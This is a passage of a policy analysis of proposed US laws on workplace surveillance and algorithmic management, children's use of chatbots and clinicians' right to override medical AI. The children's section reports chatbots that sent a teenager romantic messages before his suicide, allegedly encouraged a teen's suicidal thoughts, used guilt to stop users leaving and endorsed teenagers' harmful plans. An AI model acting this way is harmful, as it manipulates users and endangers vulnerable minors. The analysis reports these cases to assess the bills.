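- complying with employment law and other relevant laws
- protecting workers' health and safety, or the security of a building or network
- administering wages or benefits

The collection would also have to be strictly necessary and the least invasive way to achieve the purpose. An employer would have to collect as little data as possible, from as few people as possible.

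The bill requires a periodic assessment to cover at least one calendar day, which could matter a great deal in warehouses and call centers. A company could count the packages a driver delivered on Tuesday, but it could not justify scoring his idle minutes by calling that a performance assessment. It might still collect his minute-by-minute locations to plan routes, though the bill would forbid using them for anything else. A worker would have trouble proving that a manager had looked at the data for another purpose.

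Some uses would be illegal whatever the justification. Employers could not use data to identify union supporters or whistleblowers, or to predict emotions that have nothing to do with the job. They could not collect data to find out someone's immigration status unless another law required it. They could not collect data on off-duty workers, even in a company break room. For example, Amazon could have followed Normandin's car during a delivery shift, but not between shifts.

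**Disclosure and correction.** Employers would have to tell workers what data they collect, how often, why, who can see it and how it affects decisions. Workers could get a copy of their data within 30 days of asking and have errors corrected. After a decision that used the data, a worker would have at least seven days to review it, compare it with combined data on similar workers and ask the employer to reconsider. The bill doesn't require the employer to postpone the decision in the meantime.

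**Sale and sharing.** Employers could not sell or license workers' data. They could share it with a contractor, such as a payroll company, only if each worker opted in to each transfer. This rule looks unworkable. A company that pays 500 workers every two weeks through an outside firm would need 13,000 consents a year, and it's unclear how the company would pay someone who refused. The exception for transfers required by law wouldn't help much, because no law requires a company to outsource its payroll. A single consent for routine services would protect workers almost as well.

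The sharing rules are also too weak to stop employers from giving workers' data to government agencies. These agencies don't count as third parties, so, as Biometric Update points out, the ban on transfers to third parties would not apply to them. An employer barred from collecting data to determine immigration status could still give workers' addresses to immigration authorities.

The main duties would begin 60 days after enactment. By then the Labor Department would have to set up a new division and decide what form the disclosures should take, which seems unrealistic.

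### Which warehouse quotas would be illegal?

The Warehouse Worker Protection Act would ban quotas that interfere with health and safety and make companies with large warehouses disclose their quotas, according to *Norcross, Stevens, Lawler, Markey Introduce Bipartisan, Bicameral Bill* (2025), from Representative Norcross's office. *Hawley, Markey Reintroduce Warehouse Worker Protection Act*, from Senator Hawley's office, lists a ban on "speed quotas" among the bill's effects. That description is too broad, because requiring disclosure would have little point if every quota were illegal.

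Suppose a warehouse requires each worker to handle 3,000 items in a ten-hour shift. A worker who never stops has 12 seconds per item. If breaks, bathroom visits and the walks to and from them take 50 minutes, she has only 11 seconds. If 12 seconds is the fastest safe pace, she can handle 2,750 items in that time, and she can reach 3,000 only by cutting her breaks short or working faster than is safe. She could meet a quota of 2,700 at a safe pace without giving up any breaks.

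Employers would have to give workers a written description of each quota, the discipline for missing it and any bonus tied to it. Workers could also see data on their own speed. If an employer punished someone in connection with a quota within a 90-day period, the law would presume retaliation unless the employer proved otherwise.

The definition of a quota matters because companies often deny having any. The 2024 version of the bill defined quotas to include targets for the number of tasks or the speed of work, according to *Warehouse Worker Protection Act Section-by-Section* (Markey, Smith and Casey). *Warehouse Worker Protection Act Proposed in the Senate* (Smith, 2024) reported that this version also limited how companies could discipline workers over quotas.

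In addition to addressing quotas, the current bill includes federal standards on ergonomics and on medical referrals for injured workers. The ergonomics standard could be its most important provision. Congress repealed a federal ergonomics rule in 2001 under a law that bars an agency from issuing a substantially similar one unless Congress authorizes it. This bill would give that authorization.

### Which duties would have applied to the driver?

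| What happened | What the employer would have owed him | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Software tracked him | A disclosed purpose, necessary data only and no tracking off duty | Stop Spying Bosses Act |
| Software rated him | Testing before use, notice of the standards and the option of a human manager | No Robot Bosses Act |
| Software judged him inadequate | A human role in the decision and, in the Senate version, seven days' warning | No Robot Bosses Act |
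| An email dismissed him | The categories of data used, a chance to correct errors and to ask for reconsideration | Stop Spying Bosses Act |
| Automated emails answered his appeal | An appeal to a qualified person, in the House version | No Robot Bosses Act |

His being a contractor probably wouldn't have mattered under these two bills. The House texts cover anyone "performing work for remuneration" for an employer that engages at least 11 people. The Stop Spying Bosses Act explicitly covers decisions about "deactivating" a worker, which is what gig companies call cutting someone off from their app.

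The Warehouse Worker Protection Act probably wouldn't have helped him, because it would amend the Fair Labor Standards Act, which protects employees and not independent contractors. The bill covers employers with more than 200 employees at the kinds of facilities it lists, which include courier companies. A driver on a large courier company's payroll would therefore have a much better claim to its protection.

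The right to see and correct the data might have helped Normandin most. If the locked gates were the problem, other drivers' delivery records at the same buildings could have shown it. But the bill would give him those records only in combined form, and an average for all of Phoenix would have been little use to him.

### How common is this, and does it hurt people?

Software that manages workers is already common. In an OECD survey of more than 6,000 firms in six countries, published in 2025, 90 percent of the American firms used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. That figure includes firms that use only fairly harmless tools, so it doesn't show how many let software fire people. In a 2023 survey by the American Psychological Association, 51 percent of workers said their employer monitored them with technology.

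In the same survey, 56 percent of monitored workers typically felt tense or stressed at work, compared with 40 percent of unmonitored workers. Monitoring may not explain the whole gap, because employers may monitor stressful jobs more. In a 2023 review, Daniel Ravid and colleagues pooled 94 samples with about 23,000 people and found a correlation of 0.11 between monitoring and stress. Squared, that correlation means monitoring accounts for only about 1 percent of the variation in stress. They found no evidence that monitoring improved performance on average.

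Monitoring can benefit employers in particular jobs. Lamar Pierce and colleagues studied 392 restaurants that installed software to detect theft by servers. Theft fell, and revenue rose by about 7 percent, apparently because servers put more effort into selling. Markey's bill would probably allow that software, since it serves a specific purpose and uses sales records the restaurant needs anyway.

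Equitable Growth's *New workplace surveillance bill would protect U.S. workers* concludes that the risks of automated surveillance and management are "large" and will probably grow. The think tank supported an earlier version of the bill when it published this. Research on stress also suggests harm, but with a smaller average effect. The harm can still be serious in jobs where software sets the pace all day.

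Warehouses are the clearest example of such jobs. Federal statistics for 2021 show 5.5 recorded injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time warehouse workers, about twice the rate for all private industry. But warehouse work involves heavy lifting and forklifts, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to quotas.

Other evidence is more direct but has its own weaknesses. Researchers at the University of Illinois Chicago surveyed 1,484 Amazon warehouse workers in 2023, and 41 percent reported an injury on the job. People who had been hurt may have been more willing to answer. In December 2024, Bernie Sanders's committee staff reported that an internal Amazon study had linked a faster pace to injuries and that the company had rejected the study's recommendations. Amazon disputed the report and considered the study flawed. Sanders is a longtime critic of Amazon and a cosponsor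 of the warehouse bill, so his staff were not neutral, but the company's own documents are useful evidence regardless of who publishes them.

Gordon Burtch and colleagues found that Amazon warehouses with robots had about 40 percent fewer severe injuries than those without, but 77 percent more minor ones. The researchers suggest that robots took over some dangerous tasks while people had to repeat the remaining ones faster. If so, a limit on work pace would address a harm that automation can make worse.

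### What have state quota laws changed?

California's warehouse quota law took effect in January 2022. It requires employers to disclose quotas and bans those that prevent workers from taking breaks or using the bathroom. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon later passed similar laws.

The clearest change so far is that a state can penalize a company for keeping its quotas secret. In 2024, California's labor commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon appealed and said it doesn't have fixed quotas. The federal definition therefore needs to cover targets that change with coworkers' performance as well as fixed numbers.

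No convincing evidence yet shows that the state laws have reduced injuries. Amazon reports that its rate of recorded injuries fell by about a third between 2019 and 2024, but that figure also includes places without a quota law. A good study would compare similar warehouses on both sides of a state border, before and after the law. It would also have to account for any increase in workers' willingness to report injuries, which could hide a real decline.

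### Employers' objections

The No Robot Bosses Act could be expensive for small employers. Its definition of an automated system is broad enough to include a spreadsheet that averages customer ratings. A restaurant with 15 workers might need to have its scheduling app evaluated before using it and again every year.

Letting small employers rely on the vendor's evaluation would lower the cost, as it would for the audits in the AI Civil Rights Act. The notice and appeal rules cost less and would have helped Normandin more.

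The human manager option would be easier for a small shop, which already has a manager, than for a delivery app with 100,000 drivers and perhaps few people who supervise anyone. If 5 percent of the drivers opted out and one supervisor could handle 50 of them, the company would need 100 supervisors. At an illustrative $80,000 each, they would cost $8 million a year, or $80 per driver. A large company could afford that, but the cost would be much higher if most drivers opted out.

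**Safety and security.** Cameras can prevent accidents. Jeffrey Hickman and Richard Hanowski found in 2011 that cameras combined with coaching reduced risky driving incidents by more than a third at one trucking company and by about half at another. Monitoring alone may not be enough. Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller found that when the federal government began to require electronic logs of truckers' hours, drivers complied better with the limits on hours, but crashes didn't fall. Some drivers seem to have sped up to make up for lost time.

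Markey's bill allows monitoring for safety and security, which addresses most of this objection. But the ban on collecting data off duty has no security exception, and its literal wording could cover a camera at the warehouse gate that films workers on their way home. The seven-day warning is also a problem if a camera catches a driver falling asleep, which is dangerous but may not count as egregious misconduct. The sponsors could fix both problems with a sentence or two.

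**Biased managers.** Humans discriminate too. When Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 made-up applications to large American companies, applicants with distinctively Black names were about two percentage points less likely to hear back. Managers can also make worse choices than a test. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that used a job test and found that workers hired by managers who overruled its recommendations more often quit or lost their jobs sooner.

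This is a good argument against banning software from employment decisions, which the bill would not do. Managers could still see the score, and a worker who trusted the software more than the boss would not have to opt out. The argument does conflict with the word "predominantly" in the bill. If a test predicts better than a manager, the manager should follow it most of the time, and the bill leaves unclear whether that would be legal.

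### California's attempts

California came close to enacting similar rules in 2025, when its legislature approved Senate Bill 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", by Democratic state senator Jerry McNerney. According to McGraw Hill's *California Legislature OK's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2025), the bill's main rules required human oversight of software used to discipline or fire workers, advance notice that an employer uses such software, and another notice when a decision relied mainly on it. The version Fortune (2025) described that July would also have barred employers from using AI to predict workers' behavior in ways that led to action against them. Luana De Mello, a lawyer at a human resources services company, told Fortune that businesses would have to examine their systems more closely and audit them regularly.

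Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025. He shared some of the concerns but objected that businesses would have to send notices about even harmless tools, and that the restrictions on using them were too broad. He also pointed to new rules from the state's privacy agency that address some of the same issues. These objections apply more strongly to Markey's bill, because it covers more kinds of decisions and adds evaluations and an opt-out.

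State Senator McNerney tried again with a narrower bill, SB 947. It would bar employers from relying solely on software to fire or discipline workers, and would require a human to verify the software's output when it assists in those decisions, according to his office's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026). In *Lawmakers take targeted approach to regulate AI*, also from his office, McNerney said he had updated the bill to address the governor's concerns. The legislature approved it in 2026 and sent it to Newsom, whose final decision is unconfirmed.

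SB 947 would have covered Normandin's kind of dismissal if it applied to contractors, but it has nothing like Markey's broad rules on hiring, pay and schedules. A narrower federal bill might also have a better chance of passing. The House version of the No Robot Bosses Act has one Republican cosponsor, James Moylan, according to Constangy's *Keeping the “human” in human resources*, but he is Guam's delegate and can't vote on final passage.

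### Could employers still replace workers with AI?

Senator Markey's office warns in the agenda that companies could use AI to eliminate millions of jobs, and writes that AI should not give them a "blank check" to do so while workers and communities bear the costs. None of the three bills would limit such layoffs, require severance pay or retraining, or add to the 60 days' notice that federal law already requires from larger employers before many mass layoffs.

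If Amazon replaced every driver in Phoenix with self-driving vans, the decision to buy the vans would be legal under all three bills. If it kept half the drivers and used software to choose which half, the No Robot Bosses Act would apply to that choice. The drivers could challenge how the software had ranked them, but not the number of jobs cut.

The Senate bill's bargaining rule, which comes closest to a limit, would require employers to give workers' representatives advance notice and bargain in good faith over whether to introduce an automated decision system, and over its effects. But the rule concerns software that makes or informs decisions about workers, so it might not cover a robot that packs boxes. Good-faith bargaining also doesn't require the two sides to agree, and only about 6 percent of private-sector workers belong to a union.

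The Employer Handbook's *The No Robot Bosses Act* mentions a separate bill that would make employers report how many jobs AI is creating, eliminating or reshaping. Josh Hawley and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill of this kind in November 2025, but Markey left it out of his agenda. His own bills might slightly speed up the replacement of workers, because they would make it more expensive to manage people with software and leave the cost of a robot unchanged. For most jobs, though, wages and the quality of the technology will affect whether employers replace workers far more than the cost of a notice or an appeal.

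## What would change for children who use chatbots and other online services?

Markey has two bills for children. The Youth AI Privacy Act would restrict how companies design chatbots for people under 18 and what they do with young users' data. COPPA 2.0 would extend the 1998 children's privacy law to teenagers across online services. Neither bill regulates how a chatbot responds when a child mentions suicide, although the agenda's example is a boy who killed himself after months of talking to one.

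### A 15-year-old's conversation

Suppose a 15-year-old gives a chatbot company her real birth date, then asks the chatbot for help with algebra and writes about a fight with her best friend. The company knows her age, but its duties to her would depend on the version of the bill. The text Markey introduced in March left many details to FTC rules. His August replacement, the U.S. Senate's *S.4199 Markey Substitute (as modified again)* (2026), settles most of them in the bill itself.

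Under both versions, the company would have to tell her at the start that she isn't talking to a human and that AI generates the content. The March text required the company to repeat this notice at least every 30 minutes, while the August text requires that only if she returns to the conversation after 24 hours away. In a three-hour conversation, she would get at least six notices under the first version and one under the second. If she returned to the same conversation every evening from 9 to 11, she would be away for only 22 hours each time and never get a second notice, so the August rule would remind the heaviest users least often.

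More reminders that a chatbot isn't human may not help. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in 2026 that most users already know this, and that reminders could upset isolated people.

The August text would also ban several things outright:

- **Advertising.** The chatbot could recommend running shoes if she asked, but not because the seller had paid the company.
- **Rewards and alerts.** The company could not give her points or badges for using the chatbot, or send push notifications to bring her back.
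- **Imitations of a person.** It could not show typing bubbles or a sign that the chatbot is "online".
- **Unprompted messages.** The chatbot could not write to her first.
- **Training and profiling.** The company could not train AI on her personal data or use it to classify her personality and behavior.

The ban on unprompted messages also covers "any form of solicitation of engagement". A companion chatbot probably could not beg a child to stay when she says good night. Read literally, the ban might also stop a tutoring chatbot from asking whether a child wants another practice problem.

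The bill covers chatbots that simulate "interpersonal interaction", and a company might argue that its homework helper doesn't do this. Such arguments are likely, because technology companies are reportedly trying to get some of their key products exempted from state chatbot rules (McQue, 2026, *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*).

### How long could the chatbot remember her?

The March text would have required the FTC to decide how long a company could use a minor's data to shape replies. Under the August text, a company could use only personal data from the current session to generate a reply. A session begins with the minor's first message and ends 12 hours after the last one or three days after it began, whichever comes first.

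If the girl stops writing at 6 p.m. on Monday, the session ends at 6 a.m. on Tuesday. If she keeps coming back within 12 hours, it ends by 4 p.m. on Thursday. On Friday she would have to explain the fight with her friend again, even if she continued the same conversation. She could paste in her old messages, because they would then count as new data.

A parent could agree to a longer period, up to 30 days in total. Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, proposed an amendment to remove the 30-day maximum so that parents could choose any period. It passed 15 to 13 along party lines, according to LaCasse in *US Senate Commerce approves KOSA, children's AI safety bills*, but Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids' Online Safety Bills* (2026) reported that the maximum survived. LaCasse is probably right, because the Senate Commerce Committee lists a Cruz amendment among those it adopted.

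| Rule | March text | Markey's August text | Reported committee change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot isn't human | Every session, then every 30 minutes | Every conversation, then after 24 hours away | None |
| Memory | FTC sets the limit | 12 hours without a message or 3 days in total; up to 30 days with a parent's consent | No 30-day maximum |
| Rewards, alerts and typing bubbles | FTC bans them within a year | Banned directly | None |
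| FTC guidance on when a company "knows" a user's age | Within 180 days | None | None |
| Parents' right to sue | Yes | Yes | Removed, according to EPIC |

LaCasse reported that Markey agreed to drop the FTC's rulemaking. The advantage is that a slow or unwilling FTC could no longer delay the bans. But the August text has no effective date, so companies would have to comply as soon as the bill became law.

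More seriously, the memory rule could make a chatbot's replies less safe. Suppose the girl writes on Monday that she wants to die, and on Friday asks how many pills are in a bottle of painkillers. A reply that took Monday's message into account would be safer. The bill lets companies process a minor's messages to address "identified risks of harm", but the separate rule on replies has no such exception, so a cautious company might conclude that it has to ignore Monday's message. The ban on profiling has no safety exception either, but one added sentence could fix both rules.

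It is also unclear whether she could reread her old conversations. The August text forbids "handling" her messages for any purposes except producing replies and dealing with safety risks, which do not include showing her an old chat.

### What if the company doesn't know her age?

These rules apply only if the company knows the user is a minor, or if that knowledge is "fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances". The FTC or a state attorney general would ask whether a reasonable person in the company's position would have known. The bill doesn't require companies to verify ages or to collect age information they don't already collect.

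| What the girl reveals | Would the company "know"? |
|---|---|
| Her real birth date | Yes |
| A false birth date, but she writes that she is in ninth grade | Probably |
| A false birth date, and she asks for help with a poem | Probably not |
| Nothing, because she uses the chatbot without an account | Only if her messages make it obvious |

In the third case, she would get none of the bill's protections. This is a big gap because children often lie about their age online. The British regulator Ofcom found in 2022 that about a third of children aged 8 to 17 with a social media profile had registered as adults.

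The standard could also discourage companies from looking for signs of age. OpenAI began using software in ChatGPT to predict which users are under 18. Under Markey's bill, a company that did this would gain knowledge that triggers duties a less careful competitor might avoid. The competitor could still be liable for ignoring obvious clues, but "obvious" is hard to define for software that handles millions of conversations no employee reads. The March text would have required the FTC to publish examples of what counts as knowledge, and removing that requirement made the bill harder to comply with.

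### The boy in the agenda

Senator Markey's office describes a 14-year-old who died by suicide in 2024 after a chatbot sent him romantic messages for months, including on the last night of his life. The boy was Sewell Setzer III, from Florida, and the chatbot was on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to fictional characters.

Markey's bill would have stopped the app from sending him notifications and from remembering earlier sessions. It would also have required a notice that the character wasn't human, but the app already displayed a warning that everything its characters said was made up. The bill would not have banned the romantic messages or required the company to refer him to a crisis line. Limits on memory might have weakened his attachment, but nobody can know whether that would have saved him.

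### What is known about the harm?

The Pew Research Center surveyed about 1,450 Americans aged 13 to 17 in the fall of 2025 and found that 64 percent used chatbots and 28 percent used them daily. Most of this use is ordinary. About half of the teenagers surveyed had used chatbots for schoolwork, and 12 percent had used them for emotional support or advice.

Markey's bill also includes the finding that a third of teens have chosen an AI companion over a human for a serious conversation. This appears to come from a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. In that survey, the figure was a third of teens who had used AI companions, who made up about 72 percent of the sample, or roughly a quarter of all teens surveyed.

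Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024. A federal judge let most of her claims proceed in May 2025, and in January 2026 the companies agreed to settle her case and several others on terms that are not public. In another case, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had been suicidal before he used it. As of early 2026, no jury had decided whether a chatbot caused a death.

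The chat logs in these lawsuits are strong evidence of what the chatbots wrote but much weaker evidence of what would have happened without the chatbots. McQue describes a Colorado girl, Juliana, who started using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. Teenagers may turn to chatbots because they are already unhappy, and a chatbot may still make things worse for them.

In a study published in 2025, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI had 981 adults use ChatGPT for four weeks. People who used it more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, but participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The researchers randomly assigned the conversation topics. Participants assigned personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier but somewhat less dependent than those who could talk about anything, which doesn't fit the idea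 that intimate conversations create dependence.

Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced adults' loneliness in the short term about as much as talking to a person did. In another study, his team found that when users said goodbye to popular companion apps, roughly four in ten replies used tactics such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something. When the researchers tried these tactics on adults, some produced up to 14 times as much activity after the goodbye. This is good evidence for Markey's ban on soliciting engagement, but there is much less evidence that typing bubbles do any harm.

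None of these experiments included minors, so it isn't known whether teenagers would react more strongly, as the bill's findings assume.

**Tests of chatbots in a crisis.** In 2025, Ryan Brewster and colleagues tested 25 chatbots with simulated adolescent health emergencies, including suicidal thoughts. General-purpose assistants responded appropriately 83 percent of the time and companion chatbots 22 percent. The psychiatrist Andrew Clark presented ten chatbots with fictional teenagers' harmful plans, such as dropping out of school, and the chatbots endorsed them in 19 of 60 cases. Both studies used short, scripted conversations, and companies have since replaced most of the models tested. The results still suggest that the type of chatbot matters a great deal, but Markey's bill treats companions and homework assistants alike.

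Long conversations may be riskier than the short ones in these tests. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in longer conversations. Common Sense Media, which supports the bill, found that memory features can repeatedly bring up topics such as self-harm, according to *Momentum Builds for Senator Markey’s Legislation to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* (2026), published by Markey's office. Markey's limits would address the memory problem but would still allow a conversation to last all night.

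In a 2025 survey by Ryan McBain and colleagues, 13 percent of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and 93 percent of those found it helpful. People can find bad advice helpful, so this doesn't show that the advice was good. The bill would authorize $50 million a year from 2027 through 2030 for research on how chatbots and other technology affect young people, and would add questions about chatbots to national health surveys.

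### Privacy, free speech and usefulness

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objects that the bill would make companies collect more data. Daly (2026), writing for EFF in *The Youth AI Privacy Act’s Privacy Paradox*, argued that companies would put up age gates to find out which users are minors. That could mean asking every adult for a government ID or a face scan. EFF wants the same privacy protections for everyone instead.

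Supporters answer that the bill specifically doesn't require age checks. Public Knowledge, another digital rights group, defends that choice partly because courts have cited the First Amendment in striking down similar laws with mandatory age gates, according to SAN's *The privacy paradox*.

Both sides have a point. No company would have to check ages, but one worried about missing clues to a user's age might decide that checking is safer. EFF's alternative would work well for training and profiling, since few adults would mind if companies stopped training AI on their conversations. It would work badly for memory, because many adults want a chatbot to remember their job or health problems and would be annoyed by a three-day limit.

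The free speech objection is weaker against this bill than against most others. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, told the committee that several of the bills used vague standards and threatened lawful speech, Broadband Breakfast reported. But Markey's bill doesn't restrict topics, so a teenager could still ask a chatbot about sex, politics or suicide. The advertising ban and the required notices do regulate speech, so companies could challenge them. Courts also haven't settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In Garcia's case, the judge declined to hold at that early stage that it was.

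Cruz objected that persistent memory could help with language learning, according to *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (Liu, 2026). A Spanish tutor that remembers which verbs a student got wrong last month is better than one that starts over every three days. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that unlimited memory was risky for children. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, shared Cruz's concern about usefulness, favoring parental controls and narrow safeguards over rules that cut children off from useful tools.

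The bill could distinguish between kinds of memory. A record of a student's mistakes in Spanish is much less sensitive than a record of her fights with friends, and a company could keep the first without the second. Cruz's amendment leaves this choice to parents, who may not know what their child tells the chatbot.

### Should minors be allowed to use companion chatbots at all?

Other bills in Congress would go further than Markey's, either by keeping minors away from some chatbots or by giving parents control.

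| Bill | Main rule for minors | Last recorded stage |
|---|---|---|
| Youth AI Privacy Act (Markey) | Limits on data, memory and design; no age checks | Through committee, August 5 |
| GUARD Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | No companion chatbots; age verification | Out of committee, May 11 |
| CHATBOT Act (Cruz and Schatz) | Parental consent, family accounts and crisis referrals | Through committee, August 5 |
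| SAFE KIDS Act | Safer design, parental settings and independent audits | Introduced June 23 |
| Kim and Husted's bill | Parental safeguards; no romantic chats or encouragement of self-harm | Announced July 30 |

The GUARD Act is the clearest alternative to Markey's approach. The bill, formally the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), is on the calendar for a floor vote. It is apparently the bill that cleared its committee 22 to 0, according to eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls*. As introduced, it would require chatbot companies to verify every user's age, and a typed birth date would not be enough. Minors could still use a general chatbot for algebra, but not one designed to act as a friend or partner.

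This approach would protect the girl who gives a false birth date, and it targets the chatbots that did worst in Brewster's test. It would also have kept Setzer off Character.AI, if the age check had worked. Character.AI has since stopped letting minors have open-ended conversations with its characters, which shows that a company can operate under such a ban.

But every adult would have to prove their age too, and leaks of ID documents can do lasting damage. Face scans don't require documents, but they make mistakes. In 2024 tests by NIST, even good software misjudged people's ages by about three years on average, which makes it hard to tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. It is also hard to separate companions from assistants, because the same chatbot can help with algebra and act as a best friend.

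The CHATBOT Act relies on parents. A child under 13 would need a family account, and a teenager would need a parent's consent. Companies would also have to refer suicidal minors to crisis services and notify the parents of those on family accounts. These requirements fill the biggest gap in Markey's bill. But some teenagers need help because of their parents. A gay teenager with hostile parents, for example, may stop asking for help if a parent could find out. *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026) opposed the bill for the reason given in its title.

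Congress could combine these approaches. Markey's bill could include the crisis referrals from Cruz's without age checks if they applied to all users, and suicidal adults need help too. A ban on romantic chats with known minors, as in the bill by Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted, would also be easy to add and would do more for a child like Setzer than the rule on typing bubbles.

### COPPA 2.0 and the years from 13 to 16

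The parental consent rule in the 1998 law applies to services aimed at children and to other services whose operators actually know a user is under 13. Children lose all of the law's protections when they turn 13.

COPPA 2.0 would extend existing online privacy protections for children to ages 13 through 16, but teenagers would give consent themselves, The Washington Times (2026) reported. It would also limit how much data companies may collect. The bill would ban targeted advertising to children and teenagers and create an "Eraser Button" for deleting the information a company has collected about them, according to *Cassidy Legislation to Protect Children and Teens Online Passes Senate* (2026), from Senator Cassidy's office.

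| Age | 1998 law | COPPA 2.0 | Youth AI Privacy Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Parent consents | Parent consents; no targeted ads | Covered |
| 15 | Not covered | Teenager consents; no targeted ads | Covered |
| 17 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

The right to consent may do little to protect the 15-year-old. Most people tap "agree" without reading, and a teenager who wants to join her friends on an app has a strong reason to do the same. The advertising ban should help more because it doesn't depend on her choice. A video app could still show her an ad for running shoes next to a video about running, but it couldn't choose the ad by tracking her visits to shoe stores.

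COPPA 2.0 has the same weakness as the chatbot bill if a child lies about her age. The Senate version uses the same idea of implied knowledge. Markey seems to have copied the passage on age checks from one bill to the other, because the chatbot bill's passage refers to an "operator", a term from the 1998 law that the chatbot bill never defines.

### Two versions of COPPA 2.0

On March 5, 2026, the Senate passed COPPA 2.0, Markey's bill with Louisiana Republican Bill Cassidy. Markey called it a major step forward for protecting children and teens online (Office of Senator Markey, *Senator Markey Celebrates Unanimous Senate Passage*, 2026). The House included its own version in a larger package, the KIDS Act, which it passed 267 to 117 on June 29.

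The Senate and House bills may differ in how far they override state laws. As introduced, the Senate bill would override state laws only where they conflict with it, and states could protect children more strictly. A House version from December 2025 would have gone much further, overriding state laws that "relate to" its provisions. House leaders revised the package in June partly because of Democratic concerns about state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026). How far the final House text would override state laws is unconfirmed.

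Maryland bans targeted advertising to anyone under 18, while COPPA 2.0 would ban it only through age 16. The Senate's wording would leave Maryland's rule in place, but the broader House wording might override it, leaving 17-year-olds in the state with less protection than they have now.

The House and Senate disagree mostly about another bill in the package, the Kids Online Safety Act. The House version omits the duty of care, which senators consider essential, according to *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026). Richard Blumenthal called the House's revision "dead in the Senate", MediaPost reported in *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026). Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the bill's lead Republican sponsor, called the House version "toothless", according to Broadband Breakfast.

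In August, Cruz said the committee would seek votes on the Senate floor and keep negotiating with the House. The chambers still had no agreement in early October, and there has been no sign of one since. The House could avoid the dispute by passing the Senate's COPPA 2.0 as a separate bill, which would send it straight to the president.

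## Could doctors and nurses overrule a medical AI system?

The Right to Override Act (S. 2997) would let health care professionals reject a computer's recommendation when they think that is right for the patient, and would bar employers from punishing them for doing so. Markey introduced it with Richard Blumenthal on October 9, 2025. The bill is based on the assumption that human judgment makes medical decisions safer. It often does, but people also reject good advice and follow bad advice.

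### Who could overrule what?

The U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* (2025) covers anyone who employs or contracts with a health care professional, from hospital chains to schools with a nurse's office, and has no exemption for small employers. It also covers health plans and the companies that administer them. The professionals it protects include doctors, nurses, certified home health aides and the people at insurers who decide what to pay for.

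The bill would cover any software that turns clinical guidelines or training data into a prediction or recommendation, even if it isn't AI in the usual sense. That probably includes the pop-up warnings about drug interactions that hospitals have used for decades.

Each employer that uses such software would need a policy that lets professionals override it "in a timely manner". A professional could do so based on her own judgment at the time, even if she later proved wrong, as long as the decision was within her scope of practice, meaning the work her license allows. The employer would also have to train staff on the software's limits. Each of these employers, even a practice with one doctor and one nurse, would need a committee that meets every quarter and has at least as many ordinary staff as managers.

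An employer could not fire, demote or discipline a worker for overriding the AI system, or give her a worse schedule or a bad review. The Labor Department could fine the employer up to $76,987 per violation, and ten times that for repeat violations. The worker could also sue for up to three times her losses, plus $5,000 to $20,000 per violation, and a judge could put her back in her job while the case went on. But she could still face a malpractice claim if her override harmed a patient.

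### The sepsis alert in California

The agenda gives the example of an oncology nurse in California whose patient set off an alert for sepsis. Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that kills about 350,000 Americans a year, according to UC San Diego Health's *Artificial intelligence has the potential to transform medical care*. The nurse thought the alert was wrong but drew the patient's blood anyway, and the test was negative.

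Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, which summarizes the Wall Street Journal story, identifies the nurse as Melissa Beebe of UC Davis Medical Center. She believed the software had not accounted for her patient's leukemia, which can cause some of the same abnormal blood counts as an infection. She said she needed a doctor's approval to override the alert and could face discipline if she was wrong.

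Senator Markey's office writes that hospital rules required the nurse to act on the alert. UC Davis told the Journal that drawing blood after an alert was recommended but not required, and that it disciplined nurses only for overrides "blatantly against standards of care". The agenda leaves out this reply. Both accounts could be honest, because supervisors may discourage overrides that hospital policy allows.

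If the hospital is right, the bill would mainly have made sure Beebe knew her rights. If she is right, it would have protected her job even if the patient had turned out to have sepsis. It is less clear whether she could have skipped the call to the doctor. If a doctor had approved the blood draw in advance for every patient with an alert, the hospital could argue that canceling it was outside a nurse's scope of practice. It could also argue that the software only predicted sepsis and the hospital's protocol called for the blood draw. The sponsors could settle this by extending the override right to any protocol that an alert triggers.

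Beebe's case is also a fairly weak argument for overriding, because following the alert did the patient little harm and wrongly ignoring it could have killed him. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a stronger example from Nevada. After a sepsis alert, a charge nurse told Adam Hart to give an elderly woman intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone and refused, because her failing kidneys might not cope and the fluid could end up in her lungs. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead.

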